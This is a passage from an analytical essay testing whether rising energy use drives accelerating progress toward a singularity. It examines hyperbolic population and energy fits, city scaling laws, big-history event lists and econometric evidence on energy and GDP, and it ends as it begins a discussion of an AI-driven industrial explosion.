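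The flattening is better supported. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) describes Hall's chart as showing steady growth of about 2% a year until around 1970. Had that growth continued from the roughly 10 kilowatts that an American used then, use would now be about 30 kilowatts per person, but supply in the United States is 8.6 kilowatts per person.

### Did energy slow progress, or did progress need less energy?

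Hall argues that progress slowed because growth in energy use slowed. His main evidence comes from predictions that futurists made in the 1950s and 1960s. In Next Big Idea Club's *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he reports a "stark pattern" in the ones that came true and the ones that didn't. Skogsberg, in *Why we should use more energy, not less*, quotes the book as saying that the more energy a technology needed, the further it fell short of the predictions, while computing, which needed little, kept improving. Supersonic airliners and flights to the Moon fit the pattern. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, agrees with Hall's main thesis and says he has heard it from engineers all his life.

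The rival explanation is that rich economies learned to do more with the same energy, which a reader suggested to Hall had become a problem for computer science. Hall replied that efficiency gains were nothing new, since his curve had always included them. He granted that a computer running on a couple of AAA batteries can do 10,000 times the work of a 1970 machine that drew a kilowatt, but doubted that waitresses and truck drivers had gained much from this improvement. He said that if the old trend had continued, the average quality of life would have risen about tenfold.

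That expectation assumes that living standards used to rise by 4% a year, the sum of his rates for energy use and efficiency. Income per American actually grew by a little under 2% a year in the century before 1970, while energy use per person was rising, and has grown at about the same rate since, while energy use was flat or falling. If rising energy use had caused half of the progress, growth should have roughly halved after 1970. Hall has a better case if the comparison starts after the Second World War. Skogsberg cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's calculation that if productivity had kept growing at its 1957–1973 rate, Americans in 2014 would have been living in the economy of 2076. But growth in those sixteen years was exceptional, so they set a demanding benchmark.

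To explain the flattening, Skogsberg points to the high price of oil and coal, especially after the 1973 oil crisis. The Niskanen Center describes a shift in values, in which people who feel economically secure care less about accumulating goods and more about their surroundings. A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubts that there was ever a single curve and sees separate eras before coal, with coal and with oil, each ending in a plateau.

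Hall's own view of flying cars also suggests that flat energy use was a symptom of stalled technology. He says there is "no technological or economic reason" why Americans don't have them already. If so, a shortage of energy did not prevent flying cars, and Americans use less energy than his curve predicts partly because they never built the machines that would have used it. Marginal Revolution likewise treats the break as a retreat from technology, and compares it to the Ming dynasty's decision to abandon its treasure fleet.

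Computing is an awkward exception for arguments that predict a singularity from Hall's curve. Most arguments for a singularity start with computing, but it improved fastest in the decades when energy use per American was flat.

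## Growth curves that reach infinity at a fixed date

Henry Adams could only guess that growth had been speeding up for centuries. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois found such an acceleration in data on world population. They titled their paper in *Science* "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", after the day on which their formula for population reached infinity.

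### The doomsday formula

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Yakovenko, 2025, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*).

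Most animals multiply more slowly when crowding makes them compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people are different because they can communicate, form coalitions and in effect play as one team against nature. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, find Michael Kremer's later explanation more convincing. In Kremer's account, more people produce more inventions, which let the world feed more people. He assumes that population always grows up to the limit that technology sets. Growth is then proportional to the square of population, so 100 million people add a hundred times as many people each year as 10 million do.

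Korotayev and Malkov argue that humanity can be treated as one population in the year 1000 because most people already lived in a connected belt of societies from the Atlantic to the Pacific, across which ironworking had spread within a few centuries. A Tasmanian could not have learned anything from a Persian, but Tasmania had only about 4,000 people, too few to affect the total.

### When population left the curve

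The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when the world had 6.1 billion, and about 50 billion for 2023, when it had 8.06 billion.

Writers disagree about when world population departed from the formula. An essay on the SSC Podcast (2019) puts the end of the trend in 1960, Korotayev's *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024) puts it in the early 1970s, and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts it at about 1993. Much of the disagreement disappears once growth rates are separated from totals. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left before population reaches infinity, which is 1.5% in 1960, 2.2% in 1982 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked in the 1960s at about 2.2%, according to LePoire, and then fell. Population therefore first ran ahead of the formula and stayed ahead for years after growth had begun to slow. Umpleby's 1987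 paper was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By the mid-1990s, population was no longer ahead.

Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that better medicine, hygiene and food supply drove the population boom by keeping more children alive. As fewer children died, parents had fewer of them, especially in cities and where contraception was available, and growth slowed. This broke Kremer's assumption that extra output turns into extra people. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a deliberate control on population, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, although few countries set out to meet that target. The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

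Some researchers have kept the hyperbola but changed the period it covers or the date it reaches infinity. *Hominid evolution* (2010) used a later date and found no clear departure from the curve, though von Foerster's own formula was by then about 4 billion people too high. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds that the hyperbola describes the first 290 years of the industrial era better than any alternative, but that population has followed a different pattern for the last six decades.

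Yakovenko fits a hyperbola to population only from 1700 to 2000 and gets a singularity in 2030. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve, with a singularity in 3130. This undercuts von Foerster's claim that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, since her prediction from the earlier curve would have been wrong by more than a thousand years.

Since population cannot be infinite, Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast already looks wrong, because the Energy Institute's figures imply a population of about 8.2 billion in 2025, growing by about 1% a year. The world has therefore probably passed the predicted peak four years early.

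### Energy as the square of population

These population curves matter to the energy argument because energy use once seemed to follow them. Suppose that total energy use grows as the square of population, so that E = bN². Energy per person is then bN, which means that each person uses more energy as the population grows. If population is a hyperbola, N = C/(t₀ − t), substitution gives:

E = bC²/(t₀ − t)²

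This curve is steeper but becomes infinite on the same date. The date would also be the same if energy grew as N^1.5 or simply as N, because the singularity in an energy curve of this kind comes from population growth. The energy curve therefore adds no independent evidence of when, or whether, a singularity will come.

The squared relation held fairly well during the twentieth century. Population rose 3.8-fold between 1900 and 2000, so energy use should have risen about 14-fold. It rose more than ten-fold according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), and 16-fold in Smil's figures, which cover only commercial energy. Yakovenko's data on carbon dioxide offer indirect support. Between 1700 and 2000, carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population, by 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so its level is roughly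 a running total of past emissions. If that total rises linearly with population, annual emissions are proportional to annual population growth, which on a hyperbola is proportional to N².

Korotayev fitted a curve to estimates of world energy use that the physicist John Holdren published in 1991. The curve was 22,372/x^2.016 terawatts, where x is the number of years left until 2027. This is almost exactly an inverse square, and it accounted for 99% of the variation. The table compares this formula with energy use since 1972. The 1990 figure is calculated from the IPCC's growth rate.

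| Year | Korotayev's formula (terawatts) | Actual energy use (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 1990 | 15.4 | 11.6 |
| 2004 | 40 | 14.7 |
| 2025 | 5,500 | 19 |

World energy use therefore no longer fits the formula, whose estimate was a third too high by 1990 and is now nearly 300 times too high. Korotayev and Malkov found that world economic output also followed a squared hyperbola from the year 1 to 1973, a curve that reached infinity on 23 July 2005.

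The squared relation also stopped holding. *Socio-Economic Instability and the Scaling of Energy Use with Population Size* (DeLong and Burger, 2015) estimated the exponent ε in E = e₀N^ε from long historical records. An exponent above 1 means energy per person rises as population grows.

| Place | Exponent over the whole record | Before the industrial revolution | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.63 | – | – |
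| England and Wales | 1.90 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| Sweden | 2.09 | 0.35 | 2.50 |
| United States | 1.42 | – | – |

They also estimated the exponent for successive short periods. For the world, it fell from a little over 2 in the 1960s to about 1 in the 1980s, so energy per person almost stopped rising just as population growth began to slow. The exponent has risen a little since then. Between 2015 and 2025, energy supply grew by 1.4% a year and population by about 1%, which implies an exponent of about 1.4.

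Even while both curves were accelerating, energy was probably not the cause. Yakovenko attributes the speed-up in population growth around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. But Britain, the leading coal producer, mined only about 3 million tons in 1710. China, which had no major new source of energy, accounts for nearly a third of the world's population growth between 1700 and 1900. Fossil fuels can explain much of the later growth but probably not the start of the acceleration.

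### A growth equation for cities

In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and three colleagues derived a finite-time singularity from the way cities use resources. In their model, a city of N people produces resources at a rate of Y₀N^β. It spends R per person per year on upkeep, such as food, repairs and heating, and it costs c to add each new person. Whatever the city does not spend on upkeep pays for growth:

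Y₀N^β = RN + c(dN/dt)

which rearranges to

dN/dt = (Y₀/c)N^β − (R/c)N

If β is below 1, output rises more slowly than upkeep, and the city stops growing at a fixed size, as animals do. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, a bigger city has more left over per person after upkeep, so it grows faster as it gets larger.

To find the date of the singularity, let u = N^(1−β). When β is above 1, u shrinks as the city grows and reaches zero when N becomes infinite. Substituting u into the growth equation gives:

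du/dt = −(β − 1)(Y₀ − Ru)/c

While output exceeds upkeep, the right-hand side is negative, and it becomes more negative as u falls. So u reaches zero after a finite time:

t_c = −c/((β − 1)R) × ln(1 − m)

Here m is the share of output that the city initially spends on upkeep. Bettencourt and colleagues measured β for many quantities by comparing cities of different sizes in the same country. The table applies some of their exponents to a city that grows by 2% a year and spends 90% of its output on upkeep.

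| Measure of a city's output or energy use | β | Years until the model becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output, European Union | 1.26 | 49 |
| Economic output, China | 1.15 | 85 |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 107 |
| Total electricity use, Germany | 1.07 | 183 |
| Household electricity use, Germany | 1.00 | Never |

Output and wages rise faster than a city's population, but energy use rises only slightly faster or no faster. Petrol sales in American cities had an exponent of 0.79, so people in larger cities bought less petrol each. The feedback in the model therefore comes mostly from people working and inventing together, and only a small part comes from the extra energy.

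Real cities never become infinite. Bettencourt and colleagues argued that a city approaching its singularity runs short of resources and collapses unless an innovation restarts growth under new conditions. They expected these innovations to come at ever shorter intervals, because a larger city reaches its singularity sooner. If β is 1.15 and upkeep is small, a city ten times as large has 71% as much time left before its singularity.

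This holds only if the other constants stay the same. But the equation depends on the city's present size, so restarting it at that size with the same constants doesn't change the date of the singularity. To postpone the singularity, an innovation has to change the constants in a way that slows growth. If each innovation brought growth back to 2% a year and upkeep back to 90% of output, the intervals would all be equal. The claim that innovation must keep accelerating therefore depends on an assumption about how innovations change the constants that isn't part of the growth equation.

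Several later studies dispute the exponents. In 2011 the statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed output and income in American cities and found that much of the apparent regularity came from comparing city totals, which are bound to rise with population. City size predicted output per person only weakly, and a logarithmic curve, which has no finite-time singularity in this model, fitted about as well as a power law. In 2015 Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tried many ways of drawing city boundaries in England and Wales. Most quantities rose in proportion to population, and the exponents for the rest changed considerably with the boundaries.

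Comparisons between cities are also an unreliable way to predict how one city will grow. In a 2018 paper, Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy examined three decades of traffic delays in about a hundred American cities and found that individual cities did not follow the curve obtained by comparing them with one another. The same problem arises with countries. DeLong and Burger cite a comparison across countries that gave an energy exponent of 0.75, whereas their own records over time gave exponents well above 1. The model needs the exponent over time, but the 2007 measurements mostly compare cities at a single date.

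### Turning points in big history

A third group of curves tracks how often major events occur. Researchers in "big history", which treats everything from the Big Bang to the present as one story, have listed the major turning points in the evolution of life and society, such as the first mammals, stone tools and fire. They define the rate of change as one divided by the number of years between consecutive turning points.

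The physicist Alexander Panov compiled such a list in Moscow, and Theodore Modis, the physicist who replied to Chaisson, compiled another in Geneva at almost the same time. Korotayev reports that neither knew of the other's work. He fitted a curve to each:

- Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)
- Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Each fit accounts for 99.9% of the variation over four billion years. In both lists, the time left before the singularity shrinks to about a third from one turning point to the next. If one turning point happens 1,500 years before the singularity, the next comes 500 years before it and the one after that 167 years before it. Infinitely many turning points would have to occur before the final date.

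Korotayev at first distrusted the lists because he disagreed with many of the events and their dates. He took them more seriously when two independent lists gave nearly the same curve, and even more seriously when that curve matched von Foerster's formula for population. But he does not expect a singularity. He thinks the date marks the period when acceleration turns into slowdown, and that the slowdown began in the early 1970s.

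The main objection is that the compilers created the curve by choosing the events. People know much more about recent history, so a list of important events will naturally include one every few decades for modern times and one every few hundred million years for the distant past. Such a list produces a hyperbola almost automatically. Suppose each event in an invented list is between two and five times closer to the final date than the one before, with the factor chosen at random. The gap after each event is then between a half and four-fifths of the time remaining, so the rate of events multiplied by the time remaining always lies between 1.25 and 2. This random scatter is tiny compared with the change in the time remaining, which shrinks about a hundred-millionfold over four billion years. A hyperbola would therefore account for about 99.9% of the variation in the invented list, as it does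 in the real ones.

Korotayev's paper concedes that one fit "seems too good" because the definition of the rate produces the curve whatever the data are. That fit is for a companion series, the stages of the early universe after the Big Bang, and it accounts for 99.9996% of the variation. The lists for life on Earth use the same definition of the rate.

The independence of the two lists is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because both compilers knew more about recent times. The lists also differ on basic facts. Modis dates the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago, while Panov dates fire to about 650,000 years ago. The method fits both dates almost perfectly, so it cannot be very sensitive to what happened.

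The agreement on a date in the late 2020s has a similar explanation. If the time left until the singularity shrinks to a third at each turning point, the time from the last event to the singularity is half the last gap between events. A list that ends with two events 50 years apart will put the singularity 25 years after the second. A list compiled around 2003 that includes recent events will therefore tend to give a date a few decades later, just as Adams's scheme and Chaisson's graph pointed to dates near their own time.

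The lists make one testable prediction. In 2005 the singularity in Panov's list was 22 years away, so about three more turning points, each comparable to the others on the list, should have occurred by the middle of 2026. Someone could propose the smartphone or ChatGPT, but the method has no rule for deciding whether they qualify. A fair test would fix that rule before anyone looked at the dates.

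### What energy flow adds

The lists of turning points don't cover energy, and LePoire tries to connect the two. The P2P Foundation's *Connections Between Energy Use and Leadership Transitions* summarises a chapter in which he compared energy use over 500 years with changes in which country led the world. He hypothesises that energy flow drives a society through successive stages, much as stronger heating can push a fluid into new patterns of movement.

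In later work LePoire treats energy more as a condition of acceleration. He notes that extra energy does not by itself make a system more complex, and that the human brain runs on only about 20 watts. He suggests comparing real history with imagined ones, such as a world in which nuclear power quickly replaced fossil fuels, or a world without fossil fuels, where the acceleration might have stopped a step earlier. On this view, energy helps determine how close a society gets to its singularity date before growth slows. LePoire expects this slowdown in our own society, and thinks it could reduce the strain of constant change without ending progress.

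Korotayev proposes that the rate of change is proportional to the square root of world energy use, so quadrupling energy use would double the rate. He derived this formula by combining two earlier fits, one to turning points and one to Holdren's energy data, so it isn't a separate finding. The three relations also no longer agree. Energy use rose about 2.5-fold between 1972 and 2025, which by Korotayev's formula would make the rate of change 1.6 times as high, whereas Panov's curve implies a rate more than 27 times as high.

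### What a failed fit means for the feedback premise

Every hyperbola that describes a physical quantity must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity, so these curves were certain to fail. Only the timing and cause of their failure matter for the third premise, that the feedback is strong enough to produce a singularity.

The population curve failed more than half a century before the date when it was supposed to reach infinity, at a growth rate of about 2%. It is still evidence that strong feedback can last a long time. For at least 250 years, the percentage growth rate rose as the population grew, which is what an r above 1 means in the growth equations. The feedback came from people, whose inventions kept more people alive. It stopped when parents chose smaller families, while energy per person was still increasing. This history therefore doesn't show that energy caused the acceleration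 or that an energy shortage ended it.

Even a curve that still fits would not settle the question, because curves with different singular dates can fit the same data. Yakovenko recounts that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three dates fit with small changes to the exponent. Only the data after 2000 distinguished them. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a more general equation and notes that the approximation fails near the singular date. That doesn't explain the slowdown, because the general equation gives even faster growth than the hyperbola when the feedback is positive.

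The feedback through people also had a minimum duration, because a new inventor takes about twenty years to grow up. Yakovenko argues that hyperbolic growth had to break down once its timescale approached a human lifetime. By Ord's reasoning, a loop with a fixed minimum duration can never reach a true singularity. Machines that did research or built more machines would not have this twenty-year delay, and more output could again produce more inventors. Since the old loop has stopped accelerating, defending the third premise today requires showing that a loop through machines exists and that its energy supply can keep pace.

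## Statistical tests of whether energy causes economic growth

Population and energy use can rise together without one driving the other, so economists have looked for more direct tests of the first premise, that energy use drives progress. They usually measure progress by growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. In conventional growth theory, energy accounts for little of this growth.

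### The cost-share objection

Suppose a firm keeps buying energy until the last dollar it spends on energy brings in one more dollar of output. If energy is 5% of its costs, then using 1% more energy costs 0.05% of its output and raises output by about the same amount. So a 1% increase in any input should raise output by 1% times that input's share of costs. In rich countries in the late twentieth century, labour took about 70% of costs, capital such as machines and buildings about 25%, and energy about 5%.

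With these weights, energy looks almost irrelevant to growth. In 2025 world energy demand rose by 1.3% and GDP by 3.1%, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. (The Energy Institute counts energy differently and puts its growth at 1.7%.) At a weight of 0.05, the extra energy explains less than 0.07 percentage points of GDP growth, or about a fiftieth of it.

Stern (2010), in *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth*, points out that the core models of growth don't include energy. They are based on one that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, in which output depends on labour, capital and technology. Economists measure technology's contribution as the growth that labour and capital don't explain, which is called the Solow residual. In 1957 Solow estimated that this residual made up seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour of work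 between 1909 and 1949. Anyone who thinks energy drives growth has to show that energy explains a good part of the residual.

Some ecological economists reject the accounting because they treat labour and capital as products of energy, since workers need food and machines take fuel to build. In their view, energy is the only original input. Stern thinks this goes too far, because production also depends on information and on the quality of natural resources. For example, the depth and pressure of an oilfield affect how much energy it takes to extract the oil.

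### Cheap but indispensable

A better reply is that a cost share measures only the effect of a small change from the present supply. Most households spend little on water, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they could do without it. Stern expresses this with a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs:

Y = [(1 − γ)V^φ + γ(AE)^φ]^(1/φ), where φ = (σ − 1)/σ

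Y is output, V is the combined contribution of labour and capital, E is energy, A is how productively the economy uses energy, and γ sets the weight of energy. The important term is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and capital can replace energy. If σ is 1, an economy with enough machines could produce any amount of goods from a tiny amount of energy, which would violate thermodynamics. If σ is below 1, every level of output requires a minimum amount of energy.

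If σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, and A, V and today's energy use are set to 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.95 + 0.05/E).

| Energy compared with today | Output compared with today | Energy's share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 0.17 | 84% |
| One-tenth | 0.69 | 34% |
| Half | 0.95 | 10% |
| Same | 1.00 | 5% |
| Double | 1.03 | 3% |
| Unlimited | 1.05 | 0% |

Losing nine-tenths of its energy would cut this economy's output by almost a third, yet unlimited free energy would raise output by only about 5%. Energy's share of costs is also the percentage by which output rises when energy use rises by 1%, and it shrinks as energy becomes plentiful. This is the opposite of the increasing returns that a singularity requires. But energy can become a constraint again. If labour and capital grew tenfold while energy use stayed the same, output would rise only about sevenfold and energy would again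 take 34% of costs.

Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, fitted a function of this kind to two centuries of Swedish data. Swedish spending on energy fell from at least 90% of GDP in 1800 to about 10% now. The 1800 figure is so high because GDP excludes inputs used up in production; energy was about half of gross output. The share would have stayed constant if σ were 1, but Stern and Kander estimate that σ is below 1. They find that energy was the most important source of Swedish growth until the second half of the twentieth century, when technology that makes workers more productive became the most important. Their measure of energy includes its quality and how productively people used it, as well as the amount.

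Other evidence also suggests that σ is below 1. Stern cites a 2008 review of published estimates by Koetse and colleagues. It put the elasticity of substitution between capital and energy below 1, and lower for large parts of the economy than for narrow industries. One reason is that machines take energy to make. When American forest-products firms replaced fuel with equipment between 1958 and 1984, making the equipment used much of the energy saved, and in some years more than was saved.

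Madsen and colleagues studied Britain from 1700 to 1915 and found that, once they allowed for innovation, changes in coal production had no significant effect on the growth of labour productivity. This is harder to reconcile with the energy account. Stern and Kander reply that the method detects only immediate effects, and that allowing for innovation could hide the effect of coal because the British needed innovations to expand their use of it. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that the effects of coal and innovation are hard to separate using British history.

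### Useful work and the missing growth

Ayres and Warr (2005), in *Accounting for growth*, tried to explain the Solow residual. They first added raw energy to labour and capital as a third input, and found that technology still had to explain most American growth. They then replaced raw energy with "useful work", the sum of the heat people use and the work done by animals and engines. They could then reproduce American growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s with no residual, except during short periods of economic disruption.

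In *Useful work and information as drivers of economic growth* (2012), Warr and Ayres calculate useful work by multiplying primary energy by the economy's estimated average efficiency in converting it. White's law uses the same product of energy and efficiency, but per person instead of for a whole country. Their work is therefore close to a test of White's law, with GDP standing in for culture. It also uses an independent estimate of efficiency, which White never had. According to a publication list from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, Warr, Ayres and three co-authors also compared a hundred years of useful work in Austria, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

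Conversion efficiency is itself a form of technology, so technology still contributes to growth in Ayres and Warr's model even though the residual disappears. Suppose that a country burns the same amount of coal each year but raises its efficiency from 5% to 30%. Solow's method would attribute the resulting growth to technology, while Ayres and Warr's would attribute it to a sixfold increase in useful work. Their result suggests that much of what economists called technical progress before the 1970s was better engines, furnaces and power stations. It doesn't show that burning more coal in the old engines would have produced the same growth.

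Useful work must also have a weight far above its share of costs. Smil estimates that the world's useful energy grew by a little over 3% a year in the twentieth century. At a weight of 0.05, that would add less than 0.2 percentage points to annual economic growth. Ayres and Warr get their larger weight by fitting the function to the history they want to explain. In *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history*, Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2022) object that researchers can tune such functions to match the past without learning anything about the future. They quote John von Neumann's remark that "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", which is a little unfair to a function with only two. But output and useful work both rose fairly smoothly for most of the period, so a close fit between them is weak evidence that one caused the other.

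The fit worsens after 1973–74, about when energy use per American stopped growing. Ayres and Warr suspected that the model needed a fourth input, possibly information technology, and the title of the 2012 paper includes both information and useful work. Energy and efficiency therefore explain American growth better in the age of steel and electrification than in the age of computers, the more relevant period for a singularity.

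### Which comes first

Ayres and Warr's method can't distinguish between useful work producing output and richer people buying more useful work. Economists have tried to find the direction of causation from the timing of changes in energy use and GDP. Energy use *Granger-causes* GDP if past energy use and past GDP together predict GDP better than past GDP alone. Two series are *cointegrated* if each wanders over time but some fixed combination of them stays stable.

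Granger causality shows that one variable helps predict another, which doesn't establish that it is the cause. For example, households that expect a cold winter may fill their oil tanks in autumn, so oil sales would predict the cold without causing it. Still, if energy causes growth, a rise in energy use should usually come before a rise in output.

In the 2010 review, Stern concluded that energy and GDP are cointegrated, and that energy Granger-causes GDP in models that also include capital and other inputs. The other inputs matter because a firm may use less energy after buying better machines. If the model leaves out the machines, output seems to have grown without a contribution from energy or any other input.

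This conclusion looked much weaker four years later. *Is there really Granger Causality between Energy Use and Output* (Bruns, Gross and Stern, 2014) pooled about 75 single-country studies, with more than 500 tests in each direction. Many of the studies had reported significant results, but the literature as a whole showed no genuine effect. The most robust relation was from output to energy use, in studies that took energy prices into account.

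Much of the trouble came from *overfitting*. These models predict each year's value from several previous years of every variable, but most studies had only a few decades of annual data. With so many terms and so few observations, a model fits random noise, which is then mistaken for a relation. Researchers and journals also prefer significant results. Bruns and Stern (2015) developed a method to separate the effects of overfitting from those of this preference. Applying it to the same literature, they again found no genuine relation and found that overfitting explained the surplus of significant results.

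No evidence of an effect is not evidence of no effect. Stern, in *Does Energy Consumption Drive Economic Growth*, offers two reasons why the effect might be real but hard to find:

- Energy probably affects output much less than output affects energy. With a weight of 0.05, a 1% drop in energy use would lower GDP by 0.05%, which is smaller than many routine revisions to GDP figures.
- Energy use can fall for opposite reasons. A fuel shortage lowers both energy use and output, while a better engine lowers energy use and raises output, so the two cancel out in a simple test.

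Both reasons are plausible, and the first fits the model of cheap but indispensable energy. If that model is right, tests on recent data from rich countries measure the effect of energy where it is smallest. But both reasons also count against an energy-based singularity, which requires the effect to grow with the energy supply. The tests support the second premise, that progress raises energy use, better than the first.

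### Garrett's constant

Garrett, an atmospheric scientist, and his colleagues think economists compare energy with the wrong quantity. Between 1970 and 2019, world energy use rose 2.8-fold and annual GDP 4.5-fold, so output seems to be breaking free of energy. But the total of all the GDP that humanity has ever produced, adjusted for inflation, rose 2.7-fold. If W is that total and E is the year's energy use, then:

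W = wE, with w = 5.50 ± 0.21 trillion 2019 dollars per exajoule a year

Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020), in *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands*, had reported the same relation for 1980 to 2017. They explain it by inertia. In their view, civilisation uses energy to maintain everything it has ever built, including its languages and sciences, much as a snow crystal collects water vapour with branches that grew earlier.

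The relation has a startling consequence. Each year's GDP, Y, is the amount by which W grows, so:

Y = dW/dt = w × dE/dt

Output then depends on the increase in energy use, not its level. If energy use stopped growing, real output would be zero. Garrett and colleagues accept this. They say people would still buy and sell things, but inflation would cancel out the value of what they produced.

Even if the relation is exact, it doesn't produce a finite-time singularity without further assumptions. Dividing both sides by wE gives the growth rate of energy use, Y/(wE), which was about 2.5% a year in 2019. Output per unit of energy rose by about 1% a year over the half-century. If that continued, the growth rate of energy use would double to 5% in 70 years. Energy use would then grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date.

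The main weakness is that both quantities grew smoothly at about 2% a year, and any two such quantities will keep a nearly constant ratio. Because W is a running total, its fifty annual values are not independent tests and amount to roughly one coincidence between two growth rates. That coincidence depends on the total for 1970, which Garrett and colleagues reconstructed back to the year 1. Their figures imply that humanity produced about $1,300 trillion of output before 1970 and $2,200 trillion afterwards. If the earlier total were a fifth larger, W would have risen 2.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold, and if it were a fifth smaller, 3.1-fold. They say, however, that errors in the older statistics make little difference.

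The total also never depreciates, so a meal eaten in 1970 counts as much today as a dam of the same price. Garrett and colleagues answer that the usual accounting depreciates capital too quickly. They calculate that if consumption counts as a loss of value, conventional models imply that capital loses half its value in 3.5 years, although people still benefit from ancient inventions such as the alphabet. They are right that some benefits last, but the alphabet cost almost nothing to produce, so it's not clear why adding up dollars should measure lasting benefits.

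The ratio also seems to be rising. By their own figures it was 5.8 in 2019, above the average. Total past output was then growing by about 2.4% a year, while energy supply grew by 1.4% a year over the decade to 2025. At those rates the ratio would have reached about 6.2 by 2025, exceeding 5.50 by about three times the stated margin.

### More output from less energy

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of GDP. The IEA reports that the world's intensity fell by about 2% a year between 2010 and 2019, by 1.3% a year between 2019 and 2024, and by nearly 2% in 2025. Much of the slowdown and recovery came from China, where intensity fell by nearly 4% a year before 2019, by 0.6% a year from then until 2024, and by more than 3% in 2025.

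Csereklyei, Rubio-Varas and Stern (2016), in *Energy and Economic Growth*, studied 99 countries from 1971 to 2010 and found that energy use per person rises with income, but less than proportionally. For instance, if a 1% rise in income raised energy use by 0.7%, doubling income would raise energy use by about 62%.

A blockade of the Strait of Hormuz cut off much of the Middle East's oil and gas in 2026, which made the year a harsher test. The IEA expects world energy demand to be flat in 2026 while GDP grows by about 3%, according to Portfolio's *Sorsfordító lehet az olaj- és gázársokk, véget érhet az energiapazarlás kora* (2026). If output moved one for one with energy, the fall in energy growth from 1.3% to zero should have cut GDP growth by 1.3 percentage points. GDP growth has hardly changed, which is closer to what a weight of 0.05 would predict. Garrett's equation would imply zero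 output in such a year, though he and his colleagues say it can't follow individual years.

The blockade is an imperfect test because nobody knows how fast GDP would have grown without it. Energy intensity has fallen fastest in Asia, which relied most on Middle Eastern fuel. Infobae's *La eficiencia energética se acelera este año* (2026) reports improvements of 3.6% in China and 4.1% in India. But some of this came from hardship, since high prices and shortages forced many families and firms to use less energy, according to an IEA warning reported in Rinnovabili's *Efficienza energetica 2026* (2026). In industry, according to Portfolio, intensity may fall mainly because energy-hungry sectors such as petrochemicals have shrunk relative to others.

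### The rebound effect

Better efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce energy use, because it makes whatever the energy provides cheaper. Someone who buys a car that burns half as much petrol per kilometre may drive more. If they drive 20% more, they use 60% as much petrol as before instead of 50%, so they lose a fifth of the expected saving. This loss is called the *rebound effect*. If they drove more than twice as far, they would burn more petrol than before.

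The result depends on how strongly people respond to price. Let η be the percentage by which they increase their use of a service, such as driving or heating, when its price falls by 1%. If fuel is the only cost of the service, doubling efficiency halves its price. People then use 2^η times as much of the service, and their energy use is multiplied by 2^η/2 = 2^(η−1).

| Response to price (η) | Energy use after efficiency doubles |
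|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of the original |
| 0.3 | 62% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 141% |

Greater efficiency raises total energy use only if η is above 1. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this was true of steam engines, because better engines made steam power cheap enough for new uses, so Britain burned more coal. When this happens, the rebound is part of the feedback that the second premise describes.

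Falling energy intensity doesn't show that the rebound is small, because nobody can observe how much energy people would have used if efficiency hadn't improved. World output per unit of energy rose by about 60% between 1970 and 2019, yet energy use nearly tripled. In *Energy and economic growth*, Stern says only that the rebound might limit how far efficiency gains can reduce intensity. A strong rebound is hard to sustain in any one use, since people with warm houses have little reason to heat them further. But steam power kept raising the demand for coal because engineers found new uses for it, first in mines, then in mills and on railways.

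## Models of industry that reproduces itself, with energy as the speed limit

Building a robot doesn't take twenty years, as raising an inventor does. If robots could do all the work of building more robots, along with the mines, mills and power stations that supply them, production could grow as fast as the machines can copy themselves. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this an *industrial explosion* in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The physicist Damon Binder has since tried to calculate how fast this growth could be, and found energy to be the tightest limit.

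### Three stages and a first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion, because AI will probably master office work before manual work. They divide it into three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems give them instant advice and reorganise their factories.
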